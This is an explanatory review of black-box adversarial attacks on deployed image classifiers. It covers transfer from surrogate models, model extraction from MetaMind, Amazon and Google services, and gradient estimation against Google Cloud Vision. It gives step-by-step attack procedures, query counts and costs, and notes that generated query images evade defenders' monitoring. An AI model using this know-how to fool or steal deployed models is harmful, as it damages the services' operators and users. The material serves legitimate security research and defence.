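# Black-Box Attacks on Deployed Models: Through a Copy, by Direct Queries, or Both

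## What an attacker can learn from a deployed model

In a black-box attack, someone who can see only a machine-learning model's answers tries to make the model err. The attacker has no access to the model's parameters, the numbers (often many millions) that are set during training and determine every answer. The attacker can only submit inputs and receive results through an interface, such as a web service, an app or a device. Researchers call the model behind that interface the victim.

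Most of this research concerns image classifiers. An image classifier takes a photograph as a long row of pixel values, computes a score for each label on a fixed list (such as "panda" or "school bus"), and returns the label with the highest score. The scores usually add up to one, and people read them as confidence.

### Adversarial examples and the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted the pixel values by 0.007 on the network's own scale, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3%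 confidence.

The 0.007 is the perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon): the largest change that the attacker allows. For an input $x$ with true label $y$ and a model $f$, the attacker wants an $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The choice of distance determines how an attacker can distribute the change across an image. Under the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$, an attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. The Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, limits the total length of the change, so an attacker can concentrate most of it in a few pixels. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, follows common practice with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255, or sixteen of the 255 brightness steps. This limit is roughly sixteen times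 the change used in the panda example.

Such small changes can add up to a wrong answer, as in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the sum moves by about 10.5, though no single pixel has visibly changed. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train.

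In a network, the gradient does the job that the weights' signs do in the linear case. It is a list with one number per pixel value, and each number gives the rate at which the loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is) rises as that value rises. The panda attack took a single step of size ε along the signs of the gradient. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack when the gradient is known, takes many smaller steps. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with the current image $x^t$ written out:

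$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ for the loss, α for the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes. The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point near it, computes the gradient there, and moves each pixel value up or down by α. The projection Π then pulls any value that has strayed beyond ε back to the edge of the limit. After that the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses ten steps of 1.6/255 for most attacks. (The attack climbs the loss; the "descent" in its name is on the negative of the loss.)

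Mądry and colleagues treated this attack as the strongest that uses only gradients because, when they ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better solutions. Their evidence came from two sets of small images, but *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) still describes the method as the standard for evaluating and training robust models.

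Every step of the formula needs θ. A computer calculates the gradient by working backwards through the network, from the loss to the pixels, using the weights of each layer. An operator who runs the model on its own servers returns only the final output, since customers have no use for a gradient and the operator usually wants to keep the weights private. Even if a copy of the model runs on the attacker's own machine, the operator can hide the gradient by sealing the copy inside a secure enclave, a protected region of the processor.

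### Three routes without the gradient

An attacker who cannot compute the victim's gradient can use the gradient of a surrogate, a different model that the attacker holds in full. The attacker runs projected gradient descent or a variant on the surrogate, offline, and submits only the finished image to the victim. The surrogate may be a ready-made public model or an extracted surrogate, which the attacker trains on the victim's outputs. A public model requires no queries to the victim before the real attempt, so it suits, for example, a malware author who cannot test files against the scanner that a particular company uses. The drawback is that the attacker gets no feedback from the victim during the optimization and has no reliable way to tell when to stop. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, found that success on the surrogate reaches 100% almost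 immediately, while success on the victim can keep climbing long afterwards.

The direct route uses no surrogate. The attacker sends the victim a slightly altered input, looks at the answer, adjusts the input and tries again. If the victim returns confidence scores, the attacker can use a score-based attack, in which a small drop in the score for "panda" suggests that the last change helped. A decision-based attack uses only the label, so each query reveals only which side of a boundary the input is on. With either method, the attacker knows when an input has succeeded because it has been tested on the victim itself. But the query budget, the number of inputs the attacker can send, may be small because services limit request rates, charge for use and may notice the attack. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) collected published figures for attacks on Inception v3, a common test network.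 The score-based Square Attack needed 197 queries on average, and RayS, which uses only labels, needed 748.

Hybrid attacks use both a surrogate and queries to the victim during the search. In some, the attacker uses the surrogate to produce a starting image or choose which changes to try, and relies on queries for the rest of the search. In others, the attacker uses the victim's outputs to correct the surrogate until examples made on it work better.

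### Why examples transfer

Two of these routes depend on transferability, which means that an adversarial example made on one model often fools another. The transfer rate is the share of examples that do, and it varies widely. Wang and colleagues made examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a plain ten-step attack. These fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a transformer with a quite different architecture, 7.5% of the time. A simpler one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 less often (49.2%) but did better on VGG-16 (54.6%) and ViT (11.9%). The ten-step attack apparently fits the image too closely to the model it was made on. Much of the later work on transfer tries to prevent that, and GRA, a newer method in the benchmark, reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning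 based Election Systems* (2026) tested models that read votes and found some transfer between every pair, though the rate for one pair was only 0.6%.

Adversarial examples can transfer between models that share neither architecture nor training images. To explain this, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so changing an input in the same direction causes errors in all of them. This explanation works for simple models that classify handwritten digits, but it seems weaker for larger models. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) cites a finding that different models trained on ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, do not have similar weights.

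Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give a better-supported account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that do predict the label, and that any two models are likely to learn many of the same ones. To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier took it for some other class, then gave it that class as its label. The whole collection looked mislabelled to a person, but a new model trained on it did well on normal, correctly labelled test images, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that there are other causes, and cite adversarial examples that do not exploit such patterns. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) add that the boundaries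 different models draw between classes lie close together, so a change that moves an image across one model's boundary tends to move it across the other's. They also constructed cases where transfer fails.

### What the attacker has to work with

Attackers differ in what they know, and published attacks differ in what they assume. Suya and colleagues sorted their 164 attacks along four axes.

What an attacker can learn depends on whether they can query the victim before the final attempt and, if so, what it returns. A face-recognition tool may return only match or no match. Many services return scores for only the k most likely labels, known as top-k scores; in 2023 the image service Clarifai returned at most 200. A victim with a short list of labels may return a score for every one. Real interfaces can be messier. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018)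 described an attack on Google Cloud Vision, where the full list of labels was unavailable and the "confidence scores" did not seem to be probabilities.

The other two axes are the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Quality is how much the data overlap with the victim's training data, in the kind of images or in the labels. Quantity is whether there is enough data to train a useful model. If the attacker downloads a model that is already trained, the survey counts them as having no data of their own and grades quality by the data that model was trained on.

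Together the axes make a grid of 24 cells. A dash marks a cell where the survey found no attack.

| Overlap with victim's data | Amount of data | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Too little | studied | studied | one attack | studied |
| None | Enough | – | – | – | – |
| Partial | Too little | studied | – | – | studied |
| Partial | Enough | – | – | – | – |
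| Complete | Too little | studied | studied | – | studied |
| Complete | Enough | studied | studied | – | studied |

Half the grid was empty in 2023, including the cells for some realistic situations. For example, an attacker who wants to fool a medical image classifier can download many photographs that vaguely resemble the victim's training images, but will almost never get a sample of the real ones. The survey found no attacks in the rows for this situation, where data is plentiful but overlaps partially or not at all with the training data. The top-k column held only one attack, although Suya and colleagues considered it the most likely situation for a commercial service. They built a stronger top-k attack, but an attack that sees only labels still mostly beat it.

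### Counting successes

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must make $f(x') = t$ for a specific wrong label $t$ that the attacker picks in advance. Targeted attacks are much harder, especially offline. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that untargeted examples transfer far more readily than targeted ones.

The success rate is the share of attempts that work, but the definition of success varies between papers. Mahmood and Rathbun separate three conditions that a paper may impose: the label must be wrong, the attacker must stay within a query budget, and the change must stay within ε. In their example of two attacks on Inception v3, Square Attack had a reported success rate of 92.2%, and ZO-ADMM had one of 98% or 100% (their paper gives both figures). These rates are not directly comparable, because only Square Attack had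 to stay within a perturbation limit.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on which images are counted. Mahmood and Rathbun count only images that the victim labelled correctly before the attack, while Wang and colleagues' formula counts every wrong label. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, three attacks of very different strength score 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against one model specially trained to resist attacks. Because these rates are so similar, they probably consist largely of images the model would have got wrong anyway.

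Queries per success is the usual measure of efficiency for attacks that query the victim, and it can mislead in a similar way if it leaves out failed attempts. Suppose an attack has a budget of 10,000 queries per image and succeeds on 80 of 100 images, using 1,000 queries on each. Averaging over the successes gives 1,000 queries per success. But the 20 failures used their full budgets, a total of 200,000 queries, and including them raises the average to 3,500 queries per success.

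Results from different cells of the grid are also hard to compare, because the gap between two numbers may reflect what each attacker knew more than the quality of the methods. According to the survey, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that saw every score almost always succeeded. The label-only attack had less information, so its lower success rate doesn't make it a bad method. Unequal information can also make a new attack look better than it is. Suya and colleagues overturned one published lead by giving the older method the surrogates that the newer one already had.

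Transfer rates need the most careful interpretation because most of the offline attacks in the survey used surrogates whose training data matched the victim's, often ImageNet. An attacker targeting a company's private model will seldom have matching data, and success can fall sharply without it.

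## Training a copy of the victim and attacking it offline

An attacker who has no data like the victim's can send the victim whatever images are at hand, train an extracted surrogate on the labels it returns, and run the rest of the attack offline. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) were the first to demonstrate this in practice against a neural network on another company's servers, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*.

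### The digit classifier at MetaMind

MetaMind ran an online service that trained classifiers on its customers' data. The researchers opened an account and uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale handwritten digits. Training took 36 hours and produced a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. The researchers never saw its architecture, its weights or the training procedure. They could only send an image and receive a digit from 0 to 9, without a confidence score.

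In principle they could have copied the model perfectly by sending every possible image, but with 256 grey levels and 784 pixels there are $256^{784}$ of them. They tried random noise, and the surrogate failed to learn from it, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. So they started from a few real digits and used the half-trained surrogate to work out which images to send next:

1. The attacker collects a small seed set, for example ten images of each digit, and picks an architecture that suits the task (for images, a convolutional network).
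2. The attacker sends the images to the victim and records the labels.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate on the labelled images.
4. For every image in the set, the attacker makes one altered version and adds it to the set.
5. The attacker returns to step 2, where only the new images need labels.

Step 4 is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian of the surrogate $F$ is a table of derivatives with one row for each label and one column for each pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the score for that label changes as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker takes the row for the label that the victim assigned, written $\tilde{O}(x)$, and keeps only the signs:

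$$S_{\rho+1} = \left\{x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\right) : x \in S_\rho\right\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $S_\rho$ is the set after ρ rounds and λ is the step size, which was 0.1 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). Suppose the victim labels an image "7". Each pixel gets brighter by 0.1 if brightening it raises the surrogate's score for "7", and darker by 0.1 if brightening it lowers that score. This step is almost the panda attack in reverse, since it raises the score of the current label. It is meant to find directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, because the surrogate needs more labelled examples there to match the victim's boundaries.

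The union with $S_\rho$ keeps all the old images, so the set doubles each round. After six rounds, 100 seeds become $100 \times 2^6 = 6{,}400$ images. The victim labels each image once, so the whole extraction takes 6,400 queries.

The researchers ran the loop twice. One run began with 100 digits they had written on a laptop trackpad, and the surrogate reached 67.00% accuracy on MNIST's test images. The other began with 150 MNIST test images (9,600 queries by the same arithmetic), and its surrogate reached 81.20%. Both accuracies were low for the time. The researchers then altered the 10,000 test images with the one-step gradient attack at ε = 0.3. The MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the more accurate surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the trackpad one. The trackpad run needed none of the victim's training data, although Mahmood and Rathbun describe this attack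 as one in which the attacker holds part of it.

These are high rates for weak surrogates, though the conditions favored the attacker. A limit of 0.3 lets each pixel change by about 76 of the 255 brightness steps, nearly five times the 16/255 that is now common. A person can still read a black-and-white digit after a change that large, but the change would be obvious on a photograph. The victim also misclassified about 5% of unaltered digits. As ε grew, it labelled most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s, so the attacker had little control over which wrong label it gave.

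### Fewer queries, at Amazon and Google

Doubling the set every round takes many queries, so Papernot and colleagues doubled it for only the first σ rounds. In each later round, they picked κ images at random and altered only those. This reduces the total number of queries from $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ to $n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$ for $n$ seeds and $\rho$ rounds. With 100 seeds, three doubling rounds and 400 images in each later round, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. Papernot and colleagues also flipped the sign of λ every few rounds because repeated steps in one direction pushed pixels past pure black or white.

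They tested both changes against MNIST models they had trained through Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services. They copied each victim with a neural network and with a logistic regression, a simple model that weights and sums the pixels. The table gives the percentage of altered digits that the victims misclassified at ε = 0.3.

| Rounds | Queries | Amazon, from neural network | Amazon, from logistic regression | Google, from neural network | Google, from logistic regression |
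|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |
| 6, with both changes | 2,000 | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |

Eight hundred queries were enough to fool the Amazon and Google models most of the time. But Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, the kind of linear model in which many tiny changes add up most easily. The researchers could not find out what Google used. All three companies hosted real services, but the victims were digit readers that the researchers had trained on a public collection, with 92% to 95% accuracy. The experiments show that an attacker can copy a model without knowing how it works, but not that the attacker can copy a commercial product.

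### From digits to photographs

Papernot and colleagues also attacked a model that they had trained on their own machine to recognise 43 kinds of German road sign. Each colour image had 3,072 input values, compared with 784 for a digit. They started two of their surrogates from 1,000 seeds. Six doublings turn 1,000 seeds into 64,000 queries, more than the 35,000 photographs used to train the victim. Transfer rates at ε = 0.3 were lower than for digits, between 64.24% and 69.03%. A third surrogate, started from 500 seeds, was the least accurate (60.12%, against 71.42% for the others), but its adversarial examples transferred at least as well.

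Papernot's method seems to work poorly on harder images. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran it with 150,000 label-only queries against a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as frogs and lorries. Between 7.48% and 10.76% of the adversarial examples fooled the victim, depending on how they were made. The perturbation limit was 8/255, about a tenth of Papernot's, which must explain some of the drop. It can't explain all of it, because a newer extraction method called TEBA reached 55.43% with the same limit and number of queries.

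The wider literature raises similar doubts. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that attacks generally do better on MNIST than on harder datasets. One attack that sends the victim pure noise works on MNIST models but fails on CIFAR-10. Forty-five of the papers tested on CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and none attacked a vision transformer. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether these attacks work against the large models behind current commercial services.

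Attackers without suitable photographs have needed more queries. *DaST* (2020) introduced what it described as the first way to train a surrogate for adversarial attacks without any real data. Methods of this kind usually train a second network, the generator, which turns random numbers into images. The victim labels the images, the surrogate learns to match the labels, and the generator learns to produce images on which the surrogate still does badly. Early in training, the generator's images are little better than noise, but labeling them still uses queries.

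Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, list earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 models that used only artificial images. Most of these attacks needed between 1 million and 30 million queries. A common figure in the list is 20 million, which is 400 queries for every photograph in the victim's training set. *DST* (2022) tried to reduce the number of queries by adapting the surrogate's structure to the victim during training, but it still needed more than 9 million for a fairly good success rate, according to *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (2023).

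### Smaller budgets with generated photographs

Image generators trained on vast numbers of photographs have changed this. Shi and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, and made 200,000 pictures for each collection. They first trained the surrogate on these pictures with the class names as labels, which required no queries to the victim. They then sent some of the pictures to the victim, once each, and adjusted the surrogate to match the victim's answers.

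On CIFAR-10, the transfer rate of untargeted examples rose from 68.79% with 10,000 queries to 99.32% with 200,000. These figures probably come from a victim that returns confidence scores. At 150,000 queries, the same attack reached 98.68% with scores but only 70.79% with labels alone, so the near-perfect result doesn't show what an attacker could do in the MetaMind setting. Oddly, the targeted rate with labels alone was 70.72%, almost the same as the untargeted rate, although targeted rates are normally much lower.

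Most of this surrogate's accuracy came from its initial training on generated pictures. It was 80.6% accurate before the first query, and 5,000 labels from the victim raised that only to about 82%. Without the initial training, it reached just 47.9%. So at small budgets the surrogate is closer to a homemade substitute for a public model than to a copy of the victim. The attacker must know the class names and have a generator that can draw them. Frogs and lorries are easy to draw, but defects on a circuit board may not be.

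*Attackers Can Do Better* reports a comparable saving for surrogates trained on Stable Diffusion images, using only the labels the victim returned. The attack selected the images from which the surrogate was expected to learn most. With 10,000 queries, a fifth of the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set, the surrogates gave the same label as the victim on more than 75% of CIFAR-10 test images, for each of three victims. The surrogates had a head start because their weights were already trained on ImageNet. Both studies needed fewer queries partly because others had already collected and processed the real photographs.

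Past that point, better images helped more than extra queries. The surrogate's agreement with one victim was 78.55% after 10,000 queries with generated pictures and 78.79% after 20,000. It was 85.95% after 10,000 queries with real photographs of the same ten kinds of object, taken from a different collection. Testing on generated pictures also overstated how well the surrogate matched the victim. In one run, the two agreed on 97.10% of held-out generated pictures but only 70.63% of real test photographs, and an attacker without real photographs would see only the first number.

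### A close copy can be a poor surrogate

Agreement between a surrogate and its victim on ordinary photographs only weakly predicts whether adversarial examples will transfer. Oliynyk and colleagues also made adversarial examples on their surrogates, and only 0% to 16% of them fooled the victims. They suspected that the cause was their attack, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the surrogate's boundary. An image that barely crosses one model's boundary will often fall short of another's, even if the two are close. A larger change would probably have fooled the victims more often.

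Their data may contain a second reason. They trained one surrogate on 45,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 itself, using the victim's architecture. It reproduced 98.44% of the victim's correct answers but only 21.13% of its mistakes. The two models agreed on 93.50% of the images, and both were right on almost all of those. But an attacker needs both models to go wrong on the same images. The mistakes here were on unaltered photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial examples, but they show that two models can agree on most images and still make very different errors.

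Other experiments also found that a more accurate surrogate doesn't always produce attacks that transfer better. In Papernot and colleagues' tests on road signs, a less accurate surrogate did as well as more accurate ones. Shi and colleagues found that during the initial training on generated pictures, the transfer rate peaked within about five passes through the data and then declined, while accuracy kept improving, so they advise attackers to stop early. A surrogate's architecture matters too. Papernot and colleagues called its effect on digits limited, but their transfer rates at ε = 0.4 ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and removing the convolutional layers caused the largest drop.

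Extraction methods are difficult to compare by transfer rate because papers allow different maximum perturbations. In twelve papers that report a transfer rate, Oliynyk and colleagues found maximums from 0.01 to 0.9. At 0.9, an attacker can turn a nearly black pixel nearly white.

### How well offline attacks transfer now

An offline attack needs a surrogate and a procedure that turns the surrogate's gradient into an adversarial example. Much of the progress has come from improving the procedure. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses a ready-made ResNet-50 as the surrogate, not a model extracted from the victim, so differences between methods come from how they use it.

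One early way to stop repeated steps from fitting an image too closely to the surrogate was momentum, which carries over part of the previous direction:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}$$

The attacker then steps along the signs of $g_{t+1}$. The factor μ sets how much of the old direction the attacker keeps, which reduces the influence of surrogate quirks that appear in only one step. Later methods compute the gradient on transformed versions of the image, for example resized copies or copies cut into blocks and shuffled. A change that works on all these versions is less likely to depend on the details of one network. OPS, the strongest untargeted method in the benchmark, combines many such transformations with random perturbations.

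The table shows untargeted success rates in percent at ε = 16/255. The last column is the mean over seven undefended victims, leaving out ResNet-50 itself.

| Method | What it adds | VGG-16 | ViT | Mean of seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | plain repeated steps | 36.5 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 57.9 | 14.5 | 34.3 |
| DIM | random resizing and padding | 71.0 | 27.5 | 50.9 |
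| BSR | shuffled and rotated blocks | 96.8 | 54.3 | 84.5 |
| OPS | combined transformations and random perturbations | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.5 |

The mean success rate rose from about 20% to nearly 100%, with the surrogate and the limit unchanged. An attacker can also retrain the surrogate so that its examples transfer. DRA, a method that does this, reaches a mean of 88.2% on the same seven victims. Another option is to use several surrogates at once. Adding three more convolutional networks to ResNet-50 raised the momentum attack's success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%.

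Targeted attacks, which must make the victim output one chosen label, remain harder. OPS's success rate on the seven victims falls from 96.5% to 23.7% when the attack is targeted. L2T, which learns at each step which transformations to apply, reaches 77.6%, but only 41.5% on ViT. Victims trained to resist attacks are also harder to fool, and L2T's targeted success rate against one of them is 0.2%.

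The benchmark also makes extraction look unnecessary in some cases. If the victim does an ordinary ImageNet task, an attacker can download a surrogate and expect most untargeted examples to work, although this is the favourable case because both models learned from the same photographs. Extraction is for victims with unusual labels or private data, for which there is no matching model to download. Shi and colleagues attacked their surrogates only with older gradient methods (the one-step attack and plain iterative ones), so newer methods might succeed more often with the same queries. The benchmark doesn't test this because it includes no extracted surrogates.

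### Paying once

Once the surrogate is trained, each adversarial example requires only one query to the victim, to submit the finished image. The trackpad surrogate took 6,400 queries to train, and Papernot and colleagues used it to alter 10,000 digits, of which 7,872 fooled MetaMind's model, so they used less than one training query per success. A direct attack has to start a new search, with new queries, for every image. Whether the surrogate saves queries overall depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter and on whether the extraction took thousands of queries or millions.

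The training queries also need not resemble the images that the attacker later submits. During the trackpad extraction, MetaMind would have received no MNIST test digits, only digits drawn on a laptop and altered versions of them. In a direct attack, the victim receives the same picture repeatedly with small changes, which, as *DST* points out, a defender can easily track. Papernot's augmentation also leaves some pattern, since each new query is a slightly altered older one, but an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts. Generated photographs leave even less of a pattern. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a monitor shouldn't flag such pictures, because they look like what ordinary customers send, and blocking them would turn away legitimate users.

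## Estimating the gradient from confidence scores

Papernot and colleagues copied only models that they had trained themselves. In 2017 Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom, Anish Athalye and Jessy Lin attacked Google's Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service trained on Google's own data to choose among several thousand labels. They used no surrogate. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* describes how they used the confidence scores returned with the labels to find out which changes to a picture were working.

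### The skiers and the dog

The researchers took a photograph of skiers, which Cloud Vision correctly labelled "skiing" and "ski", and altered it to get the label "dog". They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. This is roughly one and a half times the limit of 16 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The altered picture still looked like the skiers, but its top label was "dog", with a score of 91%.

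For each picture, Cloud Vision returned up to ten labels, each with a score. The nine scores for the finished picture add up to 634%, so they can't be probabilities. "Snow" (84%) and "winter" (67%) were still among the labels, but "skiing" was not.

The researchers had no gradient, and because "dog" did not appear in the list for the original photograph, they also had no score to improve at first.

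### One pixel value at a time

The simplest way to measure a gradient is to nudge one pixel value up, nudge it down, and compare the results. Let $f(x)$ be a number that the attacker computes from the returned scores, such as the score for "dog". The slope for pixel value $i$ is then approximately

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

where $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position $i$. This is the method of finite differences. It takes two queries per pixel value, or $2D$ for an image with $D$ values. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a single gradient takes 536,406 queries, and projected gradient descent needs a new one at every step.

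Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made the method usable by measuring only part of the gradient in each round. They picked 128 values at random, measured their slopes with 256 queries, and changed only those values. They also searched for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the photograph, which left 3,072 values to adjust. They used the logarithms of the scores because a well-trained network often gives one label nearly all the confidence and the others tiny scores that are hard to compare directly.

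The attack fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs when any wrong label would do. The researchers stopped each attempt after 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries. They then tried the much harder task of changing one photograph's label from "bagel", which the network gave 97.0% confidence, to "grand piano", which started at 0.0006%. This time they made the pattern finer in stages and concentrated on areas where earlier changes had been largest. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, when "grand piano" had the highest score of any label at just over 0.6%.

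### Many pixel values at once

An attacker can also nudge every pixel value at the same time, each by a different random amount, and see how the score responds. If $u_1, \dots, u_q$ are lists of random numbers with one entry per pixel value, the estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i$$

where σ sets the size of the nudge. The fraction is the slope of $f$ in the direction $u_i$. Multiplying it by $u_i$ gives a crude guess at the gradient, which points along $u_i$ if the score rose and the opposite way if it fell. Each guess is mostly noise, because the effects of all the pixel values are mixed together in one number. Over many random directions the noise tends to cancel.

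Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, $x = (1, 2)$, and the victim model computes $f(x) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$. The attacker doesn't know the formula but can query the model, and learns that $f(1,2) = 7$. Let σ be 0.1, and let the two directions be $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$.

1. For the first direction, the attacker queries $f(1.1, 2.1) = 7.51$. The slope is $(7.51 - 7)/0.1 = 5.1$, so the first guess is $(5.1, 5.1)$.
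2. For the second, the attacker queries $f(1.1, 1.9) = 6.91$. The slope is $-0.9$, so the second guess is $-0.9 \times (1, -1) = (-0.9, 0.9)$.
3. The average of the two guesses is $(2.1, 3.0)$.

The true gradient is $(2, 3)$, and the estimate's small error comes from the curvature of $x_1^2$. Real attacks are much noisier. In this example, the errors in the two guesses cancel almost perfectly because there are as many directions as pixel values and the two directions are at right angles. The second guess by itself has the wrong sign for the first pixel value.

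The Cloud Vision team used a version of this estimator called natural evolution strategies, or NES. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) explain in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the work, that NES amounts to finite differences along random directions. For each direction $u$, they compared $f(x+\sigma u)$ with $f(x-\sigma u)$, which makes the estimate less noisy. They then used the estimate in place of the real gradient in projected gradient descent.

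In their ImageNet tests, each estimate used 50 queries to measure 25 directions, far too few to determine the slopes for all 268,203 pixel values. A rough calculation, which treats all pixel values as equally important, suggests that the estimate has the right sign for only about 50.4% of them. But the attacker moves every value by the same amount, up or down according to the estimated sign, so the helpful moves outnumber the harmful ones by about 2,000. This slight majority is enough when repeated over hundreds of steps. An attacker who used the same 50 queries to measure one value at a time could make only 25 helpful moves.

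The advantage depends on using the maximum norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. Under the Euclidean norm, the same rough calculation shows the two methods making equal progress per query. The Cloud Vision team said their method needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation, but they did not compare NES with ZOO directly, partly because ZOO measures changes by the Euclidean norm.

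### Getting a score for "dog"

To have a score for "dog" from the beginning, the researchers started with a photograph of a dog and gradually turned it into the skiers. They alternated between two operations:

1. They tightened the limit on how far the picture could differ from the skiing photograph, which pulled the pixel values towards it, as long as "dog" stayed in the returned list.
2. They estimated the gradient of the score for "dog" and changed the picture to raise that score, which made room for the next tightening.

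If a change pushed "dog" off the list, they tried a smaller one. If even the smallest change failed, they loosened the limit slightly and then tightened it in smaller amounts. In the ImageNet tests, the limit started at 0.5 and usually shrank by 0.001 at a time until it reached 0.05. The attack succeeded once the picture was within the final limit and the chosen label ranked first.

Neither version of the paper gives the number of queries used on Cloud Vision. The nearest figures come from Inception v3, which the researchers attacked with 1,000 photographs and a random target label for each. With every score available, they succeeded on 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, they succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624. (Without any scores, the median was 2.7 million.)

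Clarifai, another image-recognition service, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, a median attack would cost about $22 if the attacker could see every score and $113 if the attacker could see only the top one. The 3.9 million queries for the bagel would cost more than $9,000.

Some images take far more queries than the median. Ilyas and colleagues reported a mean of 24,780 queries with every score available, more than twice the later median, so a minority of difficult images probably used a large share of the total. Adversarial examples that must work outside the computer take even more queries. When they required the example to keep working after rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, the mean rose to 3.78 million.

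### Random search

An attacker can also skip the gradient altogether, make a random change, and keep it if the score moves the right way. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, which works like this:

1. The attacker picks a direction at random from a fixed set in which all the directions are at right angles.
2. The attacker adds a small step in that direction and checks the score for the correct label.
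3. If the score falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries subtracting the step instead.
4. The attacker repeats this with another direction until the label changes.

Because the directions are at right angles, the total change has a squared Euclidean length of at most $Ts^2$ after $T$ steps of size $s$, as *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore only doubles the maximum length.

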